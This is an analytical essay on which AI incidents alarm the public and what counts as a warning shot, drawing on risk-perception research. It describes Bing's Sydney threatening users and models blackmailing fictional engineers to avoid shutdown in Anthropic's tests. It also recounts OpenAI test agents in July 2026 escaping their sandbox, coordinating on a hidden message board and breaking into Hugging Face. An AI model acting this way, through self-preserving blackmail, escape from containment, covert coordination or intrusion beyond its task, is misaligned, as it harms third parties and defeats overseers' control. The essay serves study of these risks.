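# Which AI incidents trigger public alarm, and what counts as a warning shot

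## Background: incidents, warning shots and why some events frighten people more than others

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as a car crash, a theft, a false accusation or a death. Engineers and regulators study incidents to prevent similar ones. People who worry about far larger harms from AI are also interested in whether an incident could be a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that makes the rest of the world take those larger harms seriously in time. Some hope this will happen, and others doubt it.

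How much an incident alarms people depends only loosely on how much damage it did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists two very different events among its high-profile cases. In one, fraudsters used AI tools to take $25.6 million. In the other, researchers demonstrated that AI models were capable of blackmail, in a test with fictional people where nobody lost anything. Judging by news coverage rather than polls, people mostly saw the theft as a new way of committing an old crime, while the test became a stock example of AI systems turning on the people who run them. Such gaps between damage and alarm are common, and psychologists have been trying to explain them since the 1970s by comparing how people judge hazards as different as nuclear power and bicycles.

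### Incidents and near misses

Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. The main disagreement is over events that cause no actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* counts an event as an incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, also counts near harm as an incident, according to its handbook, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). Wei and Heim do the same.

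The OECD's distinction is more useful for studying alarm because it separates what happened from what might have happened. Under it, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss. The word "could" needs a stricter definition, which Atherton and McGregor provide. It is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. A scam with a cloned voice is near harm if a bank employee steps in just before the victim sends the money.

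The database normally leaves out errors that occur in testing and have no consequences outside it. By that rule, the blackmail test was neither an incident nor a near miss. Some of the most alarming things AI systems have done are therefore missing from the usual counts of AI incidents, or are recorded there under another name.

AI also has to have played a real part in the event. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. This modest standard does not require the AI to be the only cause or the developer to be at fault. Attribution is a separate matter of whether the public traces the event to AI at all and, if so, which cause or party they blame.

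### Where the harm comes from

Most discussions sort incidents by the source of harm. Four sources cover nearly everything that has happened so far:

- Misalignment: an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- Misuse: a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as in the $25.6 million fraud.
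- Accident: error or malfunction does the harm, with no harmful intent by a person and no unwanted goal in the system. A self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits someone.
- Bias: an AI system treats some groups of people unfairly worse than others. A fraud-scoring system counts foreign nationality against people who claim benefits.

Lists like this grew out of a shorter one, common by 2019, that divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. "Accident" meant any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, so it included what people now call misalignment. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories consider only the last link in the causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and pressures that make a harmful outcome likely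 no matter who is in control. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended.

Their AI example is the Uber self-driving car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death therefore resulted from a technical failure, a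 reckless decision and competition, and anyone reporting it has to choose which to put in the headline.

Recklessness is hard to classify as either accident or misuse. One participant in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed negligent but unintended harm somewhere between the two, and read the post as saying that much of the risk of catastrophe may lie there. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. If people react to who is to blame as well as to what went wrong, two accidents with the same technical cause can cause very different levels of public alarm.

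Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as lenses, several of which can fit one event. When an attacker talks a support chatbot into handing over control of somebody's account, the attacker commits a crime and the chatbot does something its owner never wanted. These sources of harm are best understood as causes that can combine in one event, and it is useful to ask which of them people noticed in each case.

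### What counts as a warning shot

The strictest definition comes from *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. An earlier version specified concern about "similar" future catastrophes, but editors dropped that word, so a pandemic that made governments more careful about AI would now qualify.

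Hardly anyone keeps to this definition in conversation. The same entry notes that people also use "warning shot" for any event that raises concern about an existential risk, whatever its size. Writers on AI often mean something in between. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, says many people expect a warning shot in the form of "a limited, sub-existential disaster", a Chernobyl for AI. Its model implies that such a disaster would not by itself slow a race between developers. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers might set up controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. If that is possible, a warning shot would not have to hurt anyone.

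In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, proposed defining a warning shot by its effect on opinion rather than its size. Among the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, the event must change the minds of more than half of those who are sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. His example was an AI system that tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. One critic replied that, by this standard, there might never be another warning shot for any existential risk. Kokotajlo accepted that events which persuade a tenth of the sceptics also deserve attention, and that a series of smaller events might have the same effect as one large one.

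Whether Covid-19 was a warning shot depends on which of these definitions is used. It was one in the broad sense, because it killed millions of people and made many others more worried about pandemics. In the narrow sense, it was one only if that added worry has reduced the chance of something worse, which is hard to establish. It probably fails Kokotajlo's test, applied to pandemics, because it would have had to convince most of the officials and scientists who had dismissed the idea that a disease could end civilisation.

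The narrow definition of a warning shot excludes every AI incident so far, because none has been a global catastrophe, while the broad one covers every worrying headline. The workable definition is an event, well short of catastrophe, that leads people to take a larger future harm seriously. Because this still defines a warning shot by its effect, identifying one requires specifying whose beliefs matter and finding evidence of what those people believed before and after the event. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open which warning shots would matter to which decision makers, and there is no reason to expect that voters, ministers and machine-learning researchers would all respond to the same one.

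Warning signs and fire alarms are easy to confuse with warning shots. A warning sign is anything that raises concern about a catastrophic risk. It need not be an incident, and the EA Forum gives an exceptionally persuasive book as a possible example. A fire alarm is a warning sign that creates common knowledge that the danger is real, so everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. People in a room slowly filling with smoke may each suspect a fire but stay seated because nobody else has moved and nobody wants to look foolish. When the bell rings, they learn little they had not guessed, but they can now stand up without embarrassment. An AI incident could persuade many people privately and still fail as a fire alarm if each of them still thought the others were unmoved.

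Surveys that ask people how worried they are about AI measure concern but not salience, which is how much AI is on their minds compared with other issues. A person can tell a pollster that AI is very worrying and then not think about it for a month, and politicians have less reason to act on that kind of worry.

### Dread, the unknown and signal value

The classic account of why some hazards frighten people more than others comes from the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. They asked people to rate how risky various hazards are, such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles. The same people also rated whether exposure to each hazard is voluntary, whether the victim has any control, how well scientists understand it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and factor analysis, a statistical technique for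 finding such groupings, reduced them to a few underlying dimensions.

Two dimensions account for most of the differences in how people perceive hazards. The first is dread, which combines a gut feeling of horror with the potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. The second is how unknown the risk is, both to the people exposed and to science. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports that dread predicts how risky laypeople think a hazard is, and how strictly they want the government to regulate it, better than the second dimension does. Experts' ratings follow expected deaths per year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they mean more than deaths by "risk".

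The same three psychologists then turned from hazards to events. Analysts at the time often modelled the social cost of an accident that kills N people as N raised to some power, usually above one, so that a single disaster with a hundred deaths weighs more than a hundred accidents with one death each. The 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, contradicted these models. It caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later cancers, yet it led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world. Slovic and colleagues argued that people also respond to an accident's signal value, which is what it reveals about trouble to come, apart from the damage it does.

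Two small studies tested the idea. In one, 21 women rated ten invented accidents that differed in the number of deaths and in how much they revealed about the risk of further accidents. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model suggests that other cars of that model are unsafe too. The women attributed more grief to accidents with more deaths. They worried more about accidents that revealed more, and thought society should put more effort into preventing a repeat of them, regardless of the number of deaths.

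In the other study, 78 students considered 30 hazards and rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning signal for society. A hazard's average rating correlated .58 with dread, .71 with unknownness and .92 with the two combined. These figures suggest that dread and unknownness were nearly independent, and together they accounted for about 84 per cent of the differences in signal value between hazards. Unknownness mattered more than dread here, whereas dread mattered more for risk and regulation. This is relevant to AI because even its makers understand it poorly.

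The numbers describe averages across people, which hide disagreement and make the results look stronger than they are. When Slovic and colleagues analyzed 95 individuals' responses one hazard at a time, the link between dread and perceived risk was weak, with correlations reaching .20 for only 13 of the 30 hazards. The theory is good at ranking hazards but poor at predicting which people will be afraid. The students' study also held deaths constant, so it could not show that deaths matter little, and the only evidence for that claim comes from the 21 women.

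*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, again found separate dimensions for dread and the unknown, but for half of the risks it examined, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension. The method now extends to AI. The Basel Risk Norms, a dataset presented in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, include AI among 1,004 sources of risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also applies the method to AI, and cites a pattern found across many technologies, in which people tend to see the ones they find useful as safer.

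People also generalise from an event to others that seem similar, though not always to the ones an engineer would consider similar. After somebody poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller, on sale in American shops, fear spread to other over-the-counter medicines but not to food, which was just as easy to tamper with. Slovic and colleagues report that the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky attributed this reaction to perceived similarity. People may likewise have grouped the $25.6 million fraud with other frauds. Someone who does this learns to distrust strange requests for money but learns very little about AI.

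### How alarm spreads

Almost nobody witnesses an AI incident, so people rely on what others tell them. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how secondhand accounts shape responses to risk. "Stations" such as scientists, public agencies, news media, campaigners and circles of friends filter out most of an event's signals, interpret the rest, attach values to them and pass them on. People's responses then have further effects, which spread to other companies and industries. For example, after Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter.

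Four features of the information about an event can increase public concern: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images call to mind. Concern can also fade, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. They cite indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as well-documented hazards that drew little public interest. A train wreck may kill many people and disturb few outside their families, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar if people conclude that those in charge do not understand or control what they are handling.

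Kasperson and colleagues also list events with high signal value, several of which involve no physical harm. The public concludes that managers are hiding something when officials resign on grounds of conscience, and that experts do not understand the hazard when scientists publicly argue over a study.

Kasperson and colleagues rightly called this a "fledgling conceptual framework". It names the stages of a public reaction but gives no rule for predicting whether a signal will grow or fade, and almost any outcome can look like amplification or attenuation afterwards. The framework is useful only when combined with the measured dimensions of dread and the unknown, which do allow a forecast.

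### What to expect from each source of harm

In theory, misalignment should cause more alarm relative to the damage done than any other kind of AI incident. Few people understand why an AI system would act against its makers' wishes, experts dispute what such behaviour means, and people can imagine it ending in catastrophe, so it scores high on both unfamiliarity and dread. A harmless test could therefore frighten people more than a large theft. The main limit on alarm is credibility, because the first few people or organisations to hear of an incident that looks staged may not pass the news on.

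When criminals misuse AI for familiar crimes such as fraud and hacking, people are likely to worry about crime rather than AI. Alarm about AI itself is likely to rise when it lets criminals do something they could not have done without it, or when the possible harm is one people dread, such as a pandemic. The size of the actual loss should matter much less.

Accidents should cause less alarm as similar ones recur. The first death caused by a self-driving car reveals something about every self-driving car, but people learn less from the hundredth, as they do from a bus crash on an icy road. Even a familiar kind of accident becomes ominous, though, when there is evidence that a company knowingly switched off a safeguard. The public response to near misses is harder to predict. They can reveal as much as a fatal accident, but they leave no victims and few pictures, so the news media have little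 to amplify.

Of the harms listed, bias seems most like radon. It works slowly, through thousands of separate decisions, on people who may not know that an algorithm was involved. It inspires little dread, and there is no single dramatic event to report. Alarm will probably come late, after journalists, courts or campaigners have connected the individual cases, and it may be directed more at the institution that used the system than at the technology.

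The deaths of young people after long conversations with chatbots do not fit neatly under any one source. Based on the theory, we would expect strong concern whatever the technical cause, because the cases are fatal and involve children, and each victim is an identifiable person with a family.

An incident can cause strong concern without being a warning shot. The students in the signal study rated what an accident reveals about later mishaps "within this type of activity", but people disagree about what type of activity an AI incident belongs to. A parent who reads about a teenager's death linked to a chatbot may conclude that chatbots are dangerous for teenagers, or that companies are releasing systems they cannot control. Only the second conclusion covers the larger harms that a warning shot is supposed to warn of.

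## Bing's Sydney and Claude's blackmail tests: alarming behaviour that hurt no one

In February 2023 Microsoft's new chatbot threatened several of its users and urged a journalist to leave his wife. In May and June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 and models from other companies had blackmailed fictional people in tests. Neither case harmed anyone. Both were cases of misalignment, which in theory should alarm people out of proportion to the damage, and both made headlines in many countries. It is less clear that either made anyone take a larger danger seriously, and several writers on AI risk have argued that events like these never will.

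### Sydney

Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, using a language model from OpenAI, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, soon got it to disclose its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its confidential rules, and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, it got his personal details right and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* quoted it as also writing that it would probably put its own survival ahead of the user's. The chatbot wrote to Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted its messages.

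In the best-known conversation, on 14 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked for two hours to the new Bing, which he had praised a week earlier. The Irish Times republished his column about it as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. It answered that such a self would be tired of its rules and would want to be free, powerful and alive. When he pressed it, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes, and a safety filter appeared to delete the message. After about an hour, it said that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, it wrote, "You're married, but you don't love your spouse." He asked for help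 buying a garden rake, and it gave sensible advice, then went back to declaring its love.

Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot on purpose and that it could not carry out any of the fantasies it described, and he did not think it was sentient. But he slept badly, and he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these systems. He now worried that they would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might eventually do dangerous things themselves.

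Other writers disagreed about whether the story was frightening or funny. TIME called it a sign of worse to come. Pringle (2023) presented it as funny in the Fortune article *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is becoming a pushy pick-up artist*. Willison (2023), in his blog post *Bing*, thought it might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI so far.

Microsoft took the calmest view. *The new Bing & Edge*, its blog post about the first week of testing, reported that 71 per cent of the ratings on the AI's answers were positive. Microsoft blamed the odd behaviour on chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and on the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that such conversations were "part of the learning process".

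On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported. The limits drew a backlash on social media. Within days Microsoft raised them to six and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By 31 March users were reporting limits of 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Bing had meanwhile reached 100 million daily users, which Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* credited partly to the chatbot. These dates are only an indirect measure of public attention, but they show that six weeks after Roose's column Microsoft felt able to allow much longer conversations, and that many customers had wanted them back almost immediately.

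People who work on AI risk were divided too. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that "Sydney is a warning shot". But 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, judged in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* that Bing was not very dangerous and was a poor example of the misalignment that should worry people most. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Hubinger was mainly surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had trained the system. He also raised the scarier hypothesis that such failures are harder to remove from larger models.

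Karnofsky, in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, answered the question in his title with "yes and no". He guessed that the chatbot was acting out the kind of story it had seen in its training text, and that it had missed some of the training that makes chatbots polite. Neither would mean it had developed goals of its own. He was disturbed that everyone had to guess at the cause, including the companies racing to build larger versions. He expected the behaviour to improve, but thought the improvement might be falsely reassuring.

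### The blackmail tests

Anthropic produced the second case on purpose. In a test it described in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company and could read the company's email. The emails said that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could, in effect, only accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that the new system shared its values. When Anthropic gave it more options, it usually preferred milder methods, such as sending pleas to the people making the decision.

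A month later Anthropic published results for 16 models from several developers. In this test an executive planned to shut the AI system down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Anthropic adapted the scenario for two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, because they kept misunderstanding the original. In the adapted version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

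The finding stayed in the news longer than Sydney's threats had. Hardly anyone remembers that Sydney threatened to blackmail a real professor two years earlier. The BBC and many other outlets covered the finding within a day or so of the first report, and the American television programme *60 Minutes* was still explaining the experiment to viewers that November. The story is easy to retell because it has a villain, a secret and a deadline, and the percentages make it sound like a measurement.

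Anthropic has reported that its Claude models from Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, onwards do not blackmail anyone in this test. This is good news, but it is hard to tell how good. Training may have improved the models' conduct in general, but the result may also be partly because newer models are better at spotting a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few weeks before Haiku, sometimes wrote that it suspected its testers had staged the situation. The scenario is also famous by now, so developers are probably training new models on text that includes accounts of it.

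### Why there may be no fire alarm

The oldest argument against relying on warning shots comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about its dangers, starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students completed questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room pretended not to care. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

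Yudkowsky blames the fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He argues that nothing will do this for AGI, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". Experts have often misjudged how close a technology was, even when they were building it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. People can also dismiss any impressive AI result by saying that the task turned out to be easier than they had thought.

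This argument is about signs that AGI is near, and a chatbot can misbehave when AGI is a long way off, so neither Sydney nor the blackmail tests can refute it or fully confirm it. But the social mechanism is the same, and Sydney gives some idea of how it works. That February someone posted *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* on LessWrong, a forum where many readers already expected AI to be dangerous. The writer volunteered to be one of the "weirdos who panic when everyone else is calm", hoping to make panic respectable. One commenter agreed that Bing was scary but said it was scary in expected ways, so anyone who had been following the field should not be much more worried than before. Another thought the alarm had been ringing for years and many people had only now heard it. Since even readers of that forum could not agree that Bing had set off the alarm, the general public was not going to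 agree either.

Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, had already questioned whether real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky thinks. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stay in their seats even though a fire alarm is ringing. A fire at a Woolworths shop in Britain killed ten people in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace argues that people get out of most dangers without an alarm, through accumulating evidence, a lot of discussion, and a few individuals who speak up early and accept the embarrassment. In her view, fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. She does not claim that an alarm for AGI will come.

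Von Hagen's experience fits Grace's picture. He told TIME that many people had dismissed warnings about AI as the product of too much science fiction, but that more of them were noticing now that the behaviour had appeared in a consumer product. Grace has in mind small contributions like a New York Times columnist admitting to losing sleep over a chatbot, which makes it slightly less embarrassing for the next person to say the same. One student's impression is weak evidence, however, and Grace's account leaves open whether the process is fast enough. She herself says that it doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. The disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about speed, because slow persuasion is useless if the dangerous systems arrive before it has worked.

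### Warnings that look like bugs

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern draws a more pessimistic lesson from the reaction to Sydney and argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an event does serious damage, people call it a disaster. If it does none, one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers will soon fix, and nothing in the event shows who is right. So people who say they will worry about AI once there has been a warning shot are saying only that they will worry once something convinces them to.

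Early warnings will also tend to look silly, because a weak system that tries to manipulate someone does it badly. Gwern compares this to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh at the child because nearly all children grow into decent people. People laugh at AI systems too, though these have no comparable record. By 2024 people had set Sydney's outbursts to music, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern adds that major industrial accidents usually follow a string of near misses. After each near miss, people had reasons to carry on, and they took the lack of consequences as evidence of safety.

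The history of the Bing limits supports much of this. So does the response to the blackmail tests, at least as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares see it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall people saying around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in laboratories, and have attempted blackmail as well. Yudkowsky and Soares call the response "a collective shrug" and predict that slightly more competent attempts will not even be news.

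Even if Gwern's argument holds, harmless events can persuade some people. Roose's worries changed within a week, and he explained in print how they had changed. One of the two readings can also be more reasonable than the other, since it is fair to call something a fixed bug only if someone found the cause. The supplement contrasts AI with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, worked out that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line had probably started the fire, and changed the design. AI developers usually respond to misbehaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Microsoft shortened the chatbot's conversations while its chief technology officer was saying that he did not know why it had behaved as it did. Whatever one thinks about superintelligence, it was too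 early in February 2023 to call that problem solved.

The circularity also disappears if people commit in advance. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a technical AI safety site, defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. One contributor suggested designing demonstrations early and asking the intended audience to agree beforehand that "something needed to be done" if the demonstration succeeded. Everyone can then see when an event fails to persuade.

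Committing in advance to what would change one's mind is harder than it sounds. A researcher in that discussion, asked what would change their mind, named an AI system taking control of a data centre, which the person asking thought would probably be too late. Some sceptical forecasters said that even the most persuasive finding on offer would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The loose predictions people made around 2010 did not bind anybody when the time came. A useful commitment would name the person making it, describe the event precisely, and state what that person will do differently afterwards.

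### Too weak to frighten, too strong to fail

Yudkowsky and Gwern both assume that there will be events to argue about, but Kokotajlo (2020) doubted this in *What are the most plausible AI Safety warning shot scenarios?*. He thought the range of ability was very narrow between a system "too stupid to do significant damage of the sort that would scare people" and one too clever to fail if it tried to take over. A system within that range would probably realise where it stood and wait until it was stronger, so a warning shot would require something to make it gamble. For example, it might gain little by waiting and so attempt an escape that it gave a 1 per cent chance of success. Kokotajlo put the probability of something like this at about 5 per cent.

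One critic in the same discussion asked whether this was true of humans. Hardly anyone could conquer a country, but many people could kill or terrify everyone who heard about them. The critic expected AI systems to fail in many frightening ways long before they could take over anything. AI employees would embezzle money, AI soldiers would desert, and AI assistants would "threaten and manipulate their users". Kokotajlo's picture also seemed to require nearly all AI systems to want to take over the world, so that a failed attempt would be the only alarming thing anyone saw. The critic gave that a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

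Within three years, events had proved the critic right about the assistants. Sydney was far outside Kokotajlo's range because it could only write, but it still frightened people. The models in the blackmail tests also acted without waiting for a better opportunity, though they had only an afternoon and an email account. OpenAI's models went further in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, but that was still far short of taking over a country.

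These cases are strong evidence against the narrow range as a claim about what scares people, but much weaker evidence against it as a claim about what would convince a sceptic of existential risk, which is what Kokotajlo meant by a warning shot. A sceptic can accept that chatbots make threats and still think that none could carry out a threat against humanity. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no intermediate disaster from which to extrapolate. Whatever does go wrong will involve a weaker system, and its developer can always say that the remedy is a smarter one.

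Many smaller events could get around this by adding up. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) suggests that effective regulation may come in many steps, only some of them warning shots. But it also explains that accumulation can backfire, because an event has to surprise people before they reconsider what they believe, and a gradual series gives them time to get used to each stage. The second chatbot to threaten a user is less surprising than the first. A series of small failures therefore has to keep getting worse, or at least keep differing in kind, to keep persuading people.

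### Contrived tests and real events

The usual objection to the blackmail tests is that Anthropic contrived them by inventing the company, planting the affair, removing the gentler options and setting a deadline. A language model trained on thousands of thrillers could reasonably continue that story with blackmail. On this view, the result reflects the story Anthropic wrote and is very weak evidence of what an AI system would do in an ordinary office.

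Anthropic conceded much of this. It said that it had deliberately narrowed the models' choices, that putting so many important facts close together might have nudged them towards using those facts, and that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. It defended the tests by saying that developers run them to find failures before customers do, and that nobody had instructed the models to blackmail anyone. It also examined whether Claude Opus 4 had treated the scenario as real. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was genuine, compared with under 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

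That comparison is the best part of Anthropic's answer. If the model had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect it to blackmail more often when it identified the fiction, but it did so far less often. The comparison isn't conclusive, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what determines its behaviour, and the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes the simplest version of the role-play objection hard to defend, and it suggests that tests could understate how badly a model would behave when it believes the stakes are real.

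The objection does apply to the percentages. The 96 per cent rate comes from one scenario that Anthropic built to produce the behaviour, and it does not show how often an assistant in a real company would try blackmail. News reports that led with the number encouraged that misreading. The tests support a more modest conclusion, that models from several competing companies were capable of choosing blackmail without being told to. A staged test can establish this as well as a real event can, and in some ways better, because researchers can repeat it, change one detail at a time and publish the transcripts. They also know that an AI system was responsible, whereas the cause of a real disaster may be disputed for years.

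A demonstration has no victim and can't prove that the danger exists outside the laboratory. It also comes from somebody with a reason to stage it. Anthropic sells AI models and presents itself as the careful company in the industry, so a suspicious reader can dismiss a frightening result as advertising. Such results would be harder to dismiss if independent testers produced them, or if the audience had agreed on the test beforehand. There seems to have been no such agreement before May 2025. People who already worried about misalignment took the blackmail as confirmation, while others could object that the scenario was scripted.

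## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026: misalignment outside the laboratory

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to. They took some internal data and credentials, and as far as anyone has established, they hurt no one. Hugging Face was a real target, unlike the one in the blackmail tests, and it reported the break-in to the police. By the end of September, OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing about it, and three other AI developers had admitted to similar incidents.

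### The test and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer) has to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack so it could decide which safeguards they would need before release. It therefore reduced the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, and relied on isolated virtual computers without internet access to contain them.

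The isolation had a gap because the agents could install software through a shared service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in earlier training runs worked out how to use this service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. On 4 July agents were using it so heavily that it crashed. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July agents stuck on their exercises had started a new message board.

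Three days later, on a Saturday, the agents began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face. Using credentials left exposed online and previously unknown software flaws, they got into dozens of the company's servers over the weekend. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover the activity, eight days after the main attack began.

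By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it or which AI model had carried it out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had conducted the intrusion from start to finish, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

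On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

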